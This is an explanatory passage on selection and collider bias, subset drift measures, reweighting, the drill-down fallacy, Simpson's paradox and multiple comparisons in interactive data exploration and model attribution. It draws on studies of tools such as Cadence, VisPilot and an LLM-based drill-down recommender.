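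Filtering on a single condition can shift many other variables in a dataset. In April 2020, 1,410 of the 486,967 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, had a COVID-19 test on record. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,556 characteristics and found that 811 of them, including blood pressure, diet, medication and local air pollution, were associated with having been tested, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Filtering the data to tested participants would therefore have shifted about a third of the characteristics examined.

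No screen has room to show all of these changes. *Selection Bias Tracking and Detailed Subset Comparison for High-Dimensional Data* (Borland, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses hospital records in which a typical query returned about 14,000 kinds of diagnosis and procedure. It gives the example of two drugs that doctors avoid prescribing together. Selecting the patients who take one drug leaves very few who take the other, and an analyst whose charts don't include the second drug will probably not notice the change.

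### Relations that the selection creates

Selecting a range can also create a correlation that does not exist in the full data. In the product model from the first section, the two inputs are independent. Among the samples with output 1, both inputs are +1 or both are −1, so their correlation is 1. Among the samples with output −1, the inputs have opposite signs, so their correlation is −1.

A milder case has two independent features, each present in half of the samples, and a high output whenever at least one is present:

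| Feature A | Feature B | Output | Share of all samples | Share of high-output samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | High | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Present | Absent | High | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Absent | Present | High | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Absent | Absent | Low | 1/4 | 0 |

Among the high outputs, each feature is present in 2/3 of the samples instead of 1/2. B is always present when A is absent, because otherwise the output would be low, but only half the time when A is present. The two features now have a correlation of −1/2.

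Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because two influences "collide" in the variable used for selection. Griffith and colleagues describe a simplified version of British testing early in the pandemic, in which only health workers and people ill enough to need a hospital were tested. Among those tested, health workers would seem to have mild cases, since everyone else had to be seriously ill to get a test. This is the two-feature model again, with "health worker" and "severe symptoms" as the features.

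Griffith and colleagues also give a rule for the direction of the false relation. Let $s_{11}$ be the probability of selecting a sample that has both features, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the probabilities for samples with only one, and $s_{00}$ the probability for samples with neither. If the features are independent to begin with, their odds ratio among the selected samples is

$$\frac{s_{11}\,s_{00}}{s_{10}\,s_{01}}$$

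An odds ratio of 1 means no relation. If one feature doubles the chance of selection, the other triples it and both together multiply it by six, the ratio is 1 and the features stay independent. If their effects add, for instance when the chance of selection is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.3 with either one and 0.5 with both, the ratio is about 0.56 and the features appear negatively related. In the product model, the selection excludes every sample with unequal inputs, so the denominator is 0 and the positive relation is as strong as possible.

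Selecting a range can also create such relations between attributions. If the two-feature model's high output is 1 and its low output is 0, and all four combinations form the reference set, the Shapley values are 1/8 for each feature when both are present and −3/8 for each when both are absent. When only one is present, it gets 3/8 and the absent one gets −1/8. The attributions of A and B have a correlation of +0.2 over all four samples, but −1 over the three high-output samples.

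This happens because a sample's Shapley values add up to its output minus the average output, and that difference is 1/4 for every high-output sample. If A's value is higher, B's must be lower. So an analyst who selects a narrow range of outputs and plots two features' attributions against each other may see a trade-off caused by the selection. With many features, the trade-off is spread over all of them and is weaker for any one pair.

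### What remains true of the model

Selecting a range doesn't change the network, so anything the analyst learns by running it on a particular sample remains true. In the product model, changing one input still reverses the output for both selected samples, and their stored attributions are still correct. But the selected samples don't support conclusions about the data in general, such as that the two inputs always agree, or that A and B are alternatives that rarely occur together.

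An analyst can also reach wrong conclusions about the model by inferring them from patterns across the selected samples. For example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal whenever the output is 1, so one of them looks redundant, but a model with only one of them could not predict the output at all.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which the obvious interpretation of a correct model is wrong. Patients eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Their glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate they ate, plus 40 if they have diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The diabetes rate is 15% regardless of what patients eat that morning.

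Among patients with a reading of 125, a large breakfast is associated with a much lower risk of diabetes. For someone who ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so diabetes is more likely, with a probability of 96%. For someone who ate 60 grams, the expected readings are 109 and 149, and the probability of diabetes is 3%.

Martin and Haufe show that this relation appears in Shapley values even if nobody selects anything. In the version they study, the expected outcome for a set of known features is an average over people who share those features. When the calculation adds breakfast to a known glucose reading, it in effect compares people with the same reading, so large breakfasts get negative attributions. A network that predicts diabetes well should lower its score after a large breakfast, so the attribution describes the model fairly,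 but it isn't evidence that breakfast protects against diabetes.

The proposed remedy is to calculate the expected outcome as if someone had set the glucose level from outside instead of observing it. Breakfast then gets no importance. The method needs a diagram of which variables cause which, and this generally can't be derived from data alone.

Selecting on an activation has similar effects, because an activation is also a function of the inputs. Suppose a unit responds equally to dogs and cats. If the dataset has nine times as many dogs as cats, about nine tenths of the images that activate the unit most will show dogs, so it will look like a dog detector. Reversing the proportions would make the same unit look like a cat detector.

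### Measuring the drift

Borland and colleagues added a warning system for selection bias to Cadence, their tool for selecting groups of patients. For every variable, Cadence compares the distribution in the current subset with the distribution in a baseline, which is normally the full set of patients from the original query. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of patients with the $i$-th value in the two groups, the drift of the variable is the Hellinger distance:

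$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big)^2}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. In the paper's example, the user starts with 1,732 patients who had been in hospital and had a pain diagnosis, and selects the 227 with obesity. Apart from variables related to obesity in the coding system, the one that drifts most is sleep apnea. It affects 59% of the subset and 29% of the baseline, a distance of about 0.22.

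The tool draws the user's selections as a tree. Each group is a circle that turns from grey to red as the average drift of its variables rises. The average leaves out the variable used in the filter and its more specific variants, because the user meant to change those. Each connecting line represents a filter, and its color shows how much drift that filter added. The user can also open a chart or a list with the largest drifts at the top. The tool also calculates the drift of broader categories, since small shifts in several kinds of heart failure can add up to a large shift in heart failure overall.

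This display is useful and would suit a drill-down on any table of data. It is harder to apply to photographs, because no column records whether a picture has a copyright tag. Even with a table, random subsets also differ from the full data, and smaller ones tend to differ more. For a yes-or-no variable that is neither very rare nor very common, the typical distance in a random subset of $n$ samples is about $\sqrt{1/(8n)}$. This is 0.02 for 227 patients, so the 0.22 for sleep apnea is far more than chance would explain. For 25 patients, however, the typical distance is 0.07. A subset can therefore turn redder near the end of a drill-down simply because it is small.

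The measure also misses the relations described above, because it treats each variable separately. In the product model, each input is +1 in half of all samples and in half of the samples with output 1. The drift of both inputs is therefore 0, although selecting the samples with output 1 raises the correlation between the inputs from 0 to 1. Griffith and colleagues warn more generally that matching averages are encouraging but do not prove that collider bias is absent.

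Three medical researchers with experience in data analysis saw a demonstration of Cadence and discussed it for an hour each. They were enthusiastic but asked how much selection bias is too much, a question Borland and colleagues left for future work. The interviews did not test whether the warnings improve users' conclusions. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) cites two earlier papers as evidence that showing a subset beside the original dataset reduces selection bias.

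### Reweighting the subset

A warning leaves the analyst with a biased subset. Borland, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Selection-Bias-Corrected Visualization via Dynamic Reweighting*, therefore added a correction similar to the one that pollsters use when too few young people answer. The user picks one or more yes-or-no variables to correct, and the tool divides the patients into subgroups by their combinations of values. If subgroup $i$ has $B_i$ of the $B$ patients in the baseline and $F_i$ of the $F$ patients in the subset, each of its members in the subset gets the weight

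$$w_i = \frac{B_i\,F}{F_i\,B}$$

With these weights, every subgroup makes up the same share of the subset as of the baseline. Applied to sleep apnea in the example above, the formula gives:

| Subgroup | Baseline | Subset | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 496 | 133 | 0.49 | 65 |
| No sleep apnea | 1,236 | 94 | 1.72 | 162 |
| Total | 1,732 | 227 | | 227 |

The weighted share with sleep apnea is 65 out of 227, or 29%, as in the baseline. The same weights can correct an aggregated explanation. Suppose a network predicts how long patients stay in hospital, and the mean attribution of age is 2 for patients with sleep apnea and 1 for the others. The unweighted mean over the subset is 1.59, and the weighted mean is 1.29. Weighting loses some precision because a few patients now count for more. If the attributions vary equally in both subgroups, the weighted mean is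 about as precise as an unweighted mean of 166 patients.

Because weights apply to patients, correcting one variable also shifts all the others. The 2020 version of Cadence shows these side effects as arrows, and a slider lets the user apply the correction partly or switch it off. This version also replaces the average drift, which hardly changes when the user corrects a few badly shifted variables among thousands. If 99 variables have a drift of 0.02 and one has a drift of 0.4, correcting that one only lowers the average from 0.024 to 0.02. The new measure raises each drift to the eighth power, averages the results and takes the eighth root, so it falls from 0.22 to 0.02 in the same case.

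In their main example, Borland and colleagues look for risk factors for opioid abuse or addiction after a hospital stay. They narrow the 1,732 patients to women with nicotine dependence, notice that lower respiratory diseases have become more common, and correct for them. The correlation between heart failure and opioid disorders then drops from over 0.2 to about 0.18, and heart failure no longer stands out as a risk factor.

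The change is small, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The choice of variable is also debatable, because smoking causes lung disease. The weights therefore shift the subset towards smokers with healthy lungs, who are not typical of women with nicotine dependence. Drift caused by the selected condition is not always a bias that should be removed.

Three health professionals, one with a medical degree and two with doctorates, saw this version. They found the interface complicated but understandable after an introduction. One applauded and wished her data warehouse already had it. They disagreed about whether the tool should block corrections it rates as unreliable or only warn about them.

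### Samples that no weight can replace

Weighting can't make up for a kind of patient who is missing from the subset, because it only changes how much the included patients count. Griffith and colleagues point out that weighting requires every member of the target population to have had some chance of selection. As with the top-ten lists in the previous section, samples outside the range had no such chance.

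In the two-feature model, every sample in the high-output subset has at least one of the two features. The three possible combinations (A only, B only, and both) are as common as one another in both the subset and the full data, so correcting for both features gives each sample a weight of 1 and leaves the correlation at −1/2. Correcting for A alone returns the share of samples with A to 1/2, but it raises the share with B from 2/3 to 3/4, further from its true value of 1/2. The professionals who tried Cadence noticed the same effect, with some variables moving away from the baseline after a correction.

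Borland and colleagues tried to guard against bad corrections with a "danger score", which measures how unlikely the difference in subgroup sizes would be if it were due to chance. It starts from the chi-square statistic, a standard measure of the gap between observed and expected counts, and adjusts it for the number of subgroups. Scores above 50 trigger a warning. Two of their own examples reveal a weakness. Both have a baseline with subgroups of 100, 200, 300 and 400:

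| Subgroups in the subset | Danger score | Weights of the remaining samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 200, 300, 400 | 86 | All 1 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | 0.06 | All 1 |

In both cases the first subgroup is missing and the weights correct nothing. The tool warns about the subset of 900 but not the subset of nine, because nine random samples could easily miss a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population. This is reasonable as a test of whether chance could explain the gap, but the weights can't fill the gap in either subset, and drill-downs end in small subsets. The tool should therefore also list empty subgroups prominently. Two of the three professionals tended to read the score as simply safe or dangerous, which makes a low score more misleading when the weights can't correct the subset.

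As the user adds variables, some subgroups will soon be empty. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and 227 patients can fill at most 227 of them. If the user chooses fewer variables, the distributions of those left out can remain far from the population's. The weights for the Indian vaccination survey accounted for age and gender but not education. According to Yang and colleagues, 74% of respondents had been to college both before and after weighting, compared with 13% of Indian adults. Although the weights included gender, the share of men fell only from 84% to 66%, when it should have been 52%, probably because many people share accounts or give a different gender on Facebook.

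### Later work: similar samples outside the range

The same research group then tried a different approach in *Improving Visualization Interpretation Using Counterfactuals* (Kaul, Borland and colleagues, 2021). Its tool, CoFact, leaves the selected samples unweighted and divides the excluded ones into two halves. One half contains the samples most similar to the selected ones in the variables not used in the filter. If this half has nearly the same outcomes as the selection, the filter variable probably matters less than it seemed to.

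In a test with 30 participants, half saw all three groups and the other half saw only the selected and excluded samples. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that the filter variable influenced the outcome. For filters that made little difference once similar samples were compared, the average rating was 3.26 with the third group and 4.32 without it. For filters that made a large difference, the third group did not significantly change the ratings.

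*Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024), an overview of the project, describes this as greater success at identifying spurious correlations. That description is generous, because the study used CoFact's own comparison to define which filters were weak. The study shows that people pay attention to the extra chart, but not that the chart is right. In a later experiment, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* (2024), which groups people were shown made no significant overall difference to how well they predicted the effect of changing a variable. Counterfactuals are also hard to learn. Four of the six experts interviewed for *Beyond Correlation* (2024) had never heard of them and struggled with the definitions, even with examples.

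### When the selected samples are the whole question

An analyst who asks only about the selected samples has no bias to correct. For example, an engineer who wants to know how many of the 400 high-scoring photographs have a copyright tag can simply count them, and weighting the count would make it wrong. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, make the same distinction for medical studies, where an estimate can be biased for the general population, the selected sample, or both.

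The reply holds for descriptions, such as counts and re-averaged attributions, but not for conclusions about causes. Mathur and Shpitser mention studies of obesity and mortality that include only people with heart disease, which obesity can cause. Such a study can get the effect of obesity wrong even for the people in it. In the two-feature model, B is present in every high-output sample where A is absent, but removing A from a high-output sample would not make B appear.

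Changing a cause can also change which samples are selected. Mathur and Shpitser describe a company that wants to reduce sick days among its current employees with a program that also influences who stays. Similarly, erasing the copyright tags would lower some horse scores and push some of the 400 photographs out of the selected range. An engineer who asks how the network would treat high-scoring photographs without tags might mean these 400 with their tags erased, or the photographs that would score highest if no picture had a tag. Editing the pictures and running the network again can answer both questions. Comparing tagged with untagged photographs among the 400 answers neither, because an untagged photograph needed other strong evidence of a horse to get into the range.

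## Comparing a subset with the wrong larger group

At each step of a drill-down, the analyst naturally compares the new subset with the previous one, which can be the wrong comparison. A subset defined by two conditions has two parent subsets, the larger groups formed by removing either condition, and a drill-down passes through only one of them. Lee, Dev and colleagues (2019) named the resulting mistake the drill-down fallacy in *Avoiding Drill-down Fallacies with VisPilot*. An analyst commits it by attributing a difference to the newly selected subset when a more general condition explains it.

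Their example uses exit polls from the 2016 US presidential election. A campaign manager starts with all voters, selects women, and then selects African-American women. Support for Hillary Clinton rises from 54% to 94% in the last step, so the manager may decide that this group is exceptional and spend the campaign's money accordingly. But 89% of all African-Americans supported Clinton, only 5 points less than among African-American women.

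| Support for Clinton | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American voters | 94% | 82% | 89% |
| White voters | 43% | 31% | 37% |
| All voters | 54% | 41% | 48% |

The 40-point jump is real, and the manager would be right to connect it with race but wrong to think it is specific to women. A campaign that acted on this mistake would overlook African-American men, 82% of whom also supported Clinton.

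The table also shows that women are 12 points ahead of men among both African-American and white voters, and that African-American voters are 51 points ahead of white voters among both women and men. The two differences add together, so being both African-American and a woman has no extra effect to explain.

The step of 5 points is smaller than the gap of 12 because African-American women are themselves part of the larger group. If a subset makes up a share $w$ of its parent, then

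$$\text{subset} - \text{parent} = (1-w)\,(\text{subset} - \text{rest of the parent})$$

For the women's 94% and the men's 82% to average 89%, women must be about 58% of the African-American voters. The women differ from the whole group by only 5 points because that difference is the men's share, 0.42, times the 12-point gap between women and men. A subset that makes up 95% of its parent group differs from it by only a twentieth of its difference from the rest, so that parent will seem to explain the subset whatever the real reason. It is therefore worth comparing a subset with the rest of each parent too.

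### The same mistake with attributions

In this constructed example, a network scores 1,000 horse photographs. A fifth of them come from a picture agency that prints a copyright tag in the bottom left corner, and half of them show a rider. The table gives the mean attribution of the corner, with the number of photographs in brackets:

| | From the agency | From elsewhere | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
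| With a rider | 2.1 (100) | 0.1 (400) | 0.50 (500) |
| Without a rider | 1.9 (100) | 0.1 (400) | 0.46 (500) |
| Both | 2.0 (200) | 0.1 (800) | 0.48 (1,000) |

An analyst who selects the photographs with riders, and then the agency's photographs among them, sees the mean rise from 0.50 to 2.1. The mean for all the agency's photographs is 2.0, so the rise has little to do with riders. An analyst who doesn't check this by removing the rider condition might conclude that the network relies on the corner only in the agency's pictures of riders. Erasing the tags from those 100 photographs would leave the other 100 tagged photographs in the training data.

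This check works only on re-averaged attributions. If the tool recomputes exact Shapley values against each subset, the values' signed means are always 0, as shown earlier, so every parent seems to explain the subset perfectly.

Sometimes neither of the larger groups that contain a subset explains its mean attribution. In the product model from the first section, the mean attribution of $x_1$ is 0 among the samples with $x_1 = +1$ and also 0 among those with $x_2 = +1$, but it is +1/2 for the sample that meets both conditions. An analyst would be right to report this difference as an effect of the combination.

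### How VisPilot chooses the comparison

VisPilot, the tool that Lee and colleagues built, selects a small set of bar charts and always includes a suitable parent for each. It measures how far apart two charts are by the Euclidean distance between their bars. If $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of category $c$ in a subset $V$ and its parent $V'$, the distance is

$$D(V,V') = \sqrt{\sum_c (p_c - q_c)^2}$$

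The most informative parent is the one at the smallest distance from the subset. African-American women voted 94% for Clinton, 4% for Trump and 2% for others. All African-Americans voted 89%, 8% and 3%, a distance of 0.06, while all women voted 54%, 41% and 5%, a distance of 0.55. VisPilot also accepts a parent nearly as close as the best one, with a default threshold of 90%, but the chart for all women does not qualify because it is more than eight times as far away.

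A chart should also tell the analyst something new. VisPilot therefore gives each chart a utility, which depends on its distance from its most informative parent among those on display, $V^*$, and on the sizes of the two groups:

$$U(V) = \frac{|V|}{|V^*|}\,D(V,V^*)$$

If no informative parent is displayed, the utility is minus infinity, so the tool cannot show the chart. The chart for African-American women has a utility of about 0.58 × 0.06, or 0.04. The low value is appropriate because anyone who has seen the chart for African-Americans could have guessed this one.

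The utility equals $w(1-w)$ times the distance between the subset and the rest of its parent, by the formula for shares given above. It therefore favours subsets that split their parent evenly. This is a sensible guard against tiny groups, but the ratio ignores absolute size. Two samples out of four get the same weight as 2,000 out of 4,000, although a difference between two groups of two could easily arise by chance.

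Finding the best set of charts is computationally hard in general, so VisPilot uses a greedy search:

1. List every combination of conditions and link each subset only to its informative parents.
2. Start with the chart for the whole dataset.
3. Consider all subsets linked to a chart already chosen, and add the one with the highest utility.
4. Repeat until the set has the number of charts that the user requested.

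In records of police stops in Connecticut, for example, the tool showed that 6.2% of all stops ended in an arrest, compared with 42.1% of stops that included a search. For searches of Asian drivers, the rate was 23.1%, which is higher than the rate for all stops but lower than the rate for all searches. Showing the chart for all searches beside it helps readers avoid mistaking 23.1% for a high arrest rate caused by the driver's race.

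The greedy search can miss effects that exist only in combination. In the product model, half of the samples with $x_1 = +1$ have output 1, as in the whole dataset, so the chart for this condition has a utility of 0. The chart for $x_1 = +1$ and $x_2 = +1$ has a utility of 0.35, the highest possible value under this formula, but the search can reach it only through a chart with a utility of 0. If the data contain other features with slight effects, VisPilot will add those first and may run out of space before it reaches the combined chart.

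### What the VisPilot study measured

Lee and colleagues recruited 18 people with 1 to 14 years of experience in data analysis. Each person worked with two datasets, the police stops and the results of an autism screening of 704 adults, and saw a different kind of dashboard for each. VisPilot produced one kind. Another showed the broadest subsets first, as a methodical analyst might. The third grouped all possible charts by shape and showed one from each group. Every dashboard had ten charts, and 12 people used each kind.

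| | VisPilot | Broadest first | Groups by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts labelled interesting, of those labelled | 66 of 76 | 61 of 81 | 51 of 73 |
| Participants who used a parent to predict an unseen chart | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Score for ranking attributes, police stops | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Score for ranking attributes, autism screening | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The ranking scores, which have a maximum of 1, measure how well participants picked out the three attributes most strongly associated with the outcome. The broadest-first dashboard did badly on the autism data because ten charts were too few to include the three most important questions. The zero in its column is also less striking than it looks, because Lee and colleagues counted comparisons with the whole population separately.

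Participants who used VisPilot also made more accurate predictions of charts they had not seen. This result is encouraging, but the tool's design makes it likely, because VisPilot tends to leave out charts that can be predicted well from their parents. The layout may also have helped, since VisPilot's charts appeared as a tree and the others appeared in a plain grid. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the chart selection.

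The study did not measure how often people commit the drill-down fallacy. The dashboards were fixed, so participants could not drill down, and no task made them likely to attribute a difference to the wrong subset. There is good reason to expect that showing the parent group helps people avoid the fallacy, but the experiment did not test this directly.

Some participants disliked having the charts chosen for them. One felt that the VisPilot dashboard was steering the viewer towards high arrest rates, and another wanted to choose the filters. A tool can leave that choice to the analyst and still offer the parents. Frontier, a later tool described in *Designing Automated Assistants for Visual Data Exploration* (Lee, 2021), has a "Generalize" option that shows the current chart with one attribute or filter removed. In its user study, however, the most useful suggestions added an attribute or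 a filter. People who are narrowing down may rarely ask for a broader view, so it seems safer to show the parents automatically.

Programs that search for subsets automatically can apply a stricter rule. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, look for groups on which a classifier performs unusually well or badly. From the score $\varphi(p)$ of a group with conditions $p$, they subtract the best score of any group defined by only some of those conditions:

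$$\varphi_{\text{new}}(p) = \varphi(p) - \max_{h\subset p}\varphi(h)$$

The rule covers all the broader groups, not only the parents. If the score is the mean corner attribution minus the overall mean, the agency's photographs score 1.52 and its photographs of riders score 1.62. Under the rule, the rider condition adds only the difference, 0.10. Siegl and colleagues tested the rule together with corrections for group size and class balance, so their results do not show how much the rule contributes by itself.

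### Simpson's paradox and the order of filters

Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole dataset reverses within its parts, is one of two related problems that are easy to confuse with the drill-down fallacy. *VISPUR* (Teng, Ahn and Lin, 2023) gives the example of a government job-training program whose participants earned less than non-participants overall, but more both among Black people and among everyone else. This is probably because Black people in the data faced greater disadvantages, so they earned less and were also more likely to join the program. An official who saw only the overall figures might have closed the program even though it worked.

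The drill-down fallacy involves comparing a subset with the larger groups that contain it, while Simpson's paradox involves comparing two separate groups, such as participants and non-participants. An analyst avoids the fallacy by removing a condition, but has to add one to discover a Simpson's paradox, and it may be one that nobody has thought of. The finer split is not always the right one, because splitting on the wrong variable can introduce the collider bias described earlier.

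The order in which an analyst applies filters can also lead to essentially the same mistake. In *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) include "drill-down bias" in a catalogue of ways charts mislead. Citing Lee and colleagues, they explain that filtering on a less relevant variable first can hide how broadly a later variable matters, so the analyst reports a finding about a small part of the data that is true of much more of it. If a tool displays every parent beside the subset, the analyst sees the same comparisons whatever the order.

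A tiny dataset from Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, makes it possible to test all three definitions on one case. It has seven records, and the table gives the number with a positive outcome:

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| $b_2$ | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Both | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 7 (57%) |

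- **Simpson's paradox:** Overall, $b_2$ does better than $b_1$, but within $a_1$ and within $a_2$ they do equally well. The trend vanishes and does not strictly reverse, which the definition used by Yang and colleagues also counts as a paradox.
- **Drill-down fallacy:** An analyst who selects $b_2$ and then $a_2$ sees the rate rise from 67% to 100%, and may think that the combination is special. The parent $a_2$ already has a rate of 100%.
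- **Filter order:** If the analyst selects $b_2$ first, that step adds 10 points and $a_2$ adds 33. In the reverse order, $a_2$ adds 43 points and $b_2$ adds nothing.

All three problems occur together here, but they can also occur separately. In the election data, women are ahead of men in both racial groups and overall, so there is no Simpson's paradox. Race adds 40 or 41 points and gender adds 6 or 5, depending on the order of the filters. The order therefore hardly changes the size of the steps, only how widely the finding seems to apply. In the product model, the average output stays at 0 when the analyst selects $x_1 = +1$ and rises to 1 when the analyst then selects $x_2 = +1$, so the whole increase is attributed to $x_2$. In the reverse order, it is attributed to $x_1$. There is no drill-down fallacy, because neither parent group explains the result, and no Simpson's paradox, because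 the effect of $x_1$ is positive in one half of the data and negative in the other.

When the credit each condition gets depends on the order in which the conditions are applied, the Shapley formula from the first section can divide the credit neutrally, treating the conditions as the players. Averaged over both orders, race accounts for 40.5 points of the 46-point difference between all voters and African-American women, and gender accounts for 5.5. In the product model, each condition gets half.

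The seven records also show a limit of checking parents. The subset $b_2$ has only one condition, so its only parent is the whole dataset, and the analyst compares its 67% with the dataset's 57%. The screen does not show that $b_2$ does better only because more of its records belong to $a_2$. Removing conditions can show that a finding is too specific, but it cannot reveal a cause outside the conditions the analyst chose.

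### When a language model recommends the next selection

With many columns, an analyst may want help in choosing where to go next. *Interactive Data Exploration with Smart Drill-Down* (2014) presents a method that shows only the most interesting combinations of values, instead of every value of one column in arbitrary order. *Intelligent Drill-Down* (2026) adapts its scoring for a system in which a language model interprets the user's request, draws the charts, writes comments on them and recommends three directions. The score of a candidate condition $r$, given the set $R$ of conditions already in use, is

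$$\text{Score}(r \mid R) = \text{MCount}(r,R)\times\sum_{f\in r}\alpha_f\log_2|f|$$

MCount is the number of groups of data that $r$ covers and $R$ does not. For each field $f$ in the condition, $|f|$ is the number of values the field can take, and $\alpha_f$ is how relevant the language model judges the field to be to the user's question. If coverage and relevance are equal, a field with 16 values scores four times as high as a yes-or-no field, because $\log_2 16$ is 4 and $\log_2 2$ is 1.

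This score does not protect against the drill-down fallacy, because it involves no comparison between a subset and its parents and does not depend on the outcome. Randomly shuffling the votes among the voters in the exit poll would leave the scores for race and gender unchanged. The paper mentions the fallacy only in its review of earlier work.

The interface helps a little by letting users keep several lines of exploration open at once. But its trail of links contains only the steps they took. Someone who went from all voters to women to African-American women would find the chart for women in the trail, but would have to think of opening a new branch to see the chart for all African-Americans.

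In the paper's demonstration, an analyst looks at people with a stress level above 7, narrows the data to those under 28, and finds higher average stress among young people in rural areas. This pattern could be specific to young people, or it could hold for rural areas in general. The obvious check is to remove the age condition, but the analyst goes back and explores caffeine instead.

In the user study, 20 students of computing or data science explored two datasets for 20 minutes each, once with the full system and once with a reduced version that lacked written insights, the use of past interactions and the more elaborate recommendations. They recorded an average of 6.6 insights with the full system and 3.9 with the reduced version, and rated their exploration paths as more appropriate with the full system. An insight counted if the participant confirmed it from the charts and wrote it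 down, so the study measured how many insights people found, not whether those insights were true or described the right group.

The paper reports that mindfulness practice is a critical factor in low anxiety among women, and presents this finding as especially deep. It gives no figure for men or for everyone, so readers can't tell whether women differ from men in this respect.

The language model also introduces errors. In a separate test with GPT-5, 9.7% of the generated chart code failed to run, and the hallucination rate for the written insights was 14%. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, but it would still rank directions by a score that ignores the parents. Adding the parents would not be difficult. A subset with three conditions has only three parents, and the analyst has already seen one while drilling down, so the system would need to draw only two more charts.

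## Searching many subsets of the same data

Extra charts can help an analyst find the right comparison, but every comparison is also another chance to mistake noise for a pattern. Even if the data contain no real effects, a test at the 5% level gives a positive result one time in twenty. An analyst who runs $m$ independent tests on such data gets at least one false positive with probability

$$1-(1-0.05)^m$$

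For 20 tests this is 64%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

The problem remains when some effects are real. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) describes an analyst who tests 100 possible correlations. Ten of them are real, and the test detects a real one 80% of the time. On average, the analyst finds eight real correlations and 4.5 false ones, because 5% of the other 90 also pass the test. About 36% of the discoveries are therefore false. The false discovery rate is the average share of discoveries that are false.

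A drill-down offers far more than 100 comparisons. Five histograms with ten bins each give the analyst 50 bins to click. If the tool redraws every histogram with ten new bins after each click, there are 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 possible sequences of three selections. Even if the bins stay fixed and the analyst uses each histogram only once, three selections can lead to 10,000 different subsets. If the data were pure noise, a test at the 5% significance level would flag about 500 of them.

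No analyst looks at all of these, but some programs search on a similar scale. In *VizRec*, De Stefani, Kraska and colleagues (2018) examine systems that check thousands of charts in seconds and recommend those that differ most from the one on the screen. They ran one such system, SeeDB, on a survey with 35 mostly unrelated questions, including whether people played Pokémon Go. SeeDB recommended charts that seemed to link people's votes to various beliefs, and some of these links failed statistical checks. More data would help only up to a point, because enough filters will leave too few records in any dataset.

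The amount of searching matters when the analyst draws conclusions about new data, but not when the analyst only wants to find something in the data at hand. Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, give the example of a tool for house hunters. If a buyer finds a suitable house after applying hundreds of filters, the house is still suitable.

### Why the highest average is too high

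Searching also exaggerates effect sizes. Suppose an analyst has 50 separate subsets of 25 samples, and a feature's attributions have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in all of them. Each subset's average then has a standard error of 0.2. A subset the analyst picks in advance will average 0, give or take this error, but the highest of the 50 averages will be about 0.45, because the largest of 50 independent normal values is, on average, 2.25 standard errors above the mean.

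| Averages compared | Chance that at least one differs significantly from 0 | Expected highest average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.31 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.37 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.65 |

Another 25 samples of the same kind as the winning subset would again average about 0.

Real effects look too large for the same reason. If the true means of the 50 subsets also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the observed averages have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}$, or 0.28. The highest observed average will be about 0.64, but the true mean of that subset will be only about 0.32, so the analyst will overestimate a real effect by a factor of two.

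### Choices that depend on earlier results

If the list of tests is fixed, an analyst can correct for multiple testing simply by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction. Each of 20 tests then has to reach a level of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. A drill-down has no fixed list, because the analyst chooses each selection after seeing the result of the last one and would have chosen differently if the data had come out differently.

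Gelman and Loken compared this kind of search in 2013 to walking through a garden of forking paths, where every route seems predetermined because the walker makes the choices implicitly. Pu and Kay apply the idea to visual tools. These tools rarely distinguish between exploring data and confirming a finding, and they let people try hundreds of filters quickly. Pu and Kay define the problem as any uncorrected freedom in the analysis that makes the results untrustworthy, so an analyst can have it after running a single test, or none.

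A drill-down through pure noise shows how. Take 400 photographs in which the attributions of some feature have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are unrelated to everything else. The analyst makes two selections:

1. The analyst divides the photographs into ten groups of 40 by brightness and selects the group with the highest average. The standard error of each average is 0.16, so the highest of the ten will be about 0.24.
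2. The analyst divides these 40 photographs into ten groups of four by file size and again selects the highest. The standard error is now 0.5, so the best group will be about 0.77 above the average of the 40, which makes 1.01 in total.

The average for the last four photographs is two standard errors above 0. About half of such drill-downs end with a result that passes an ordinary test at the 5% level, and an analyst who ran only that test would honestly report one comparison.

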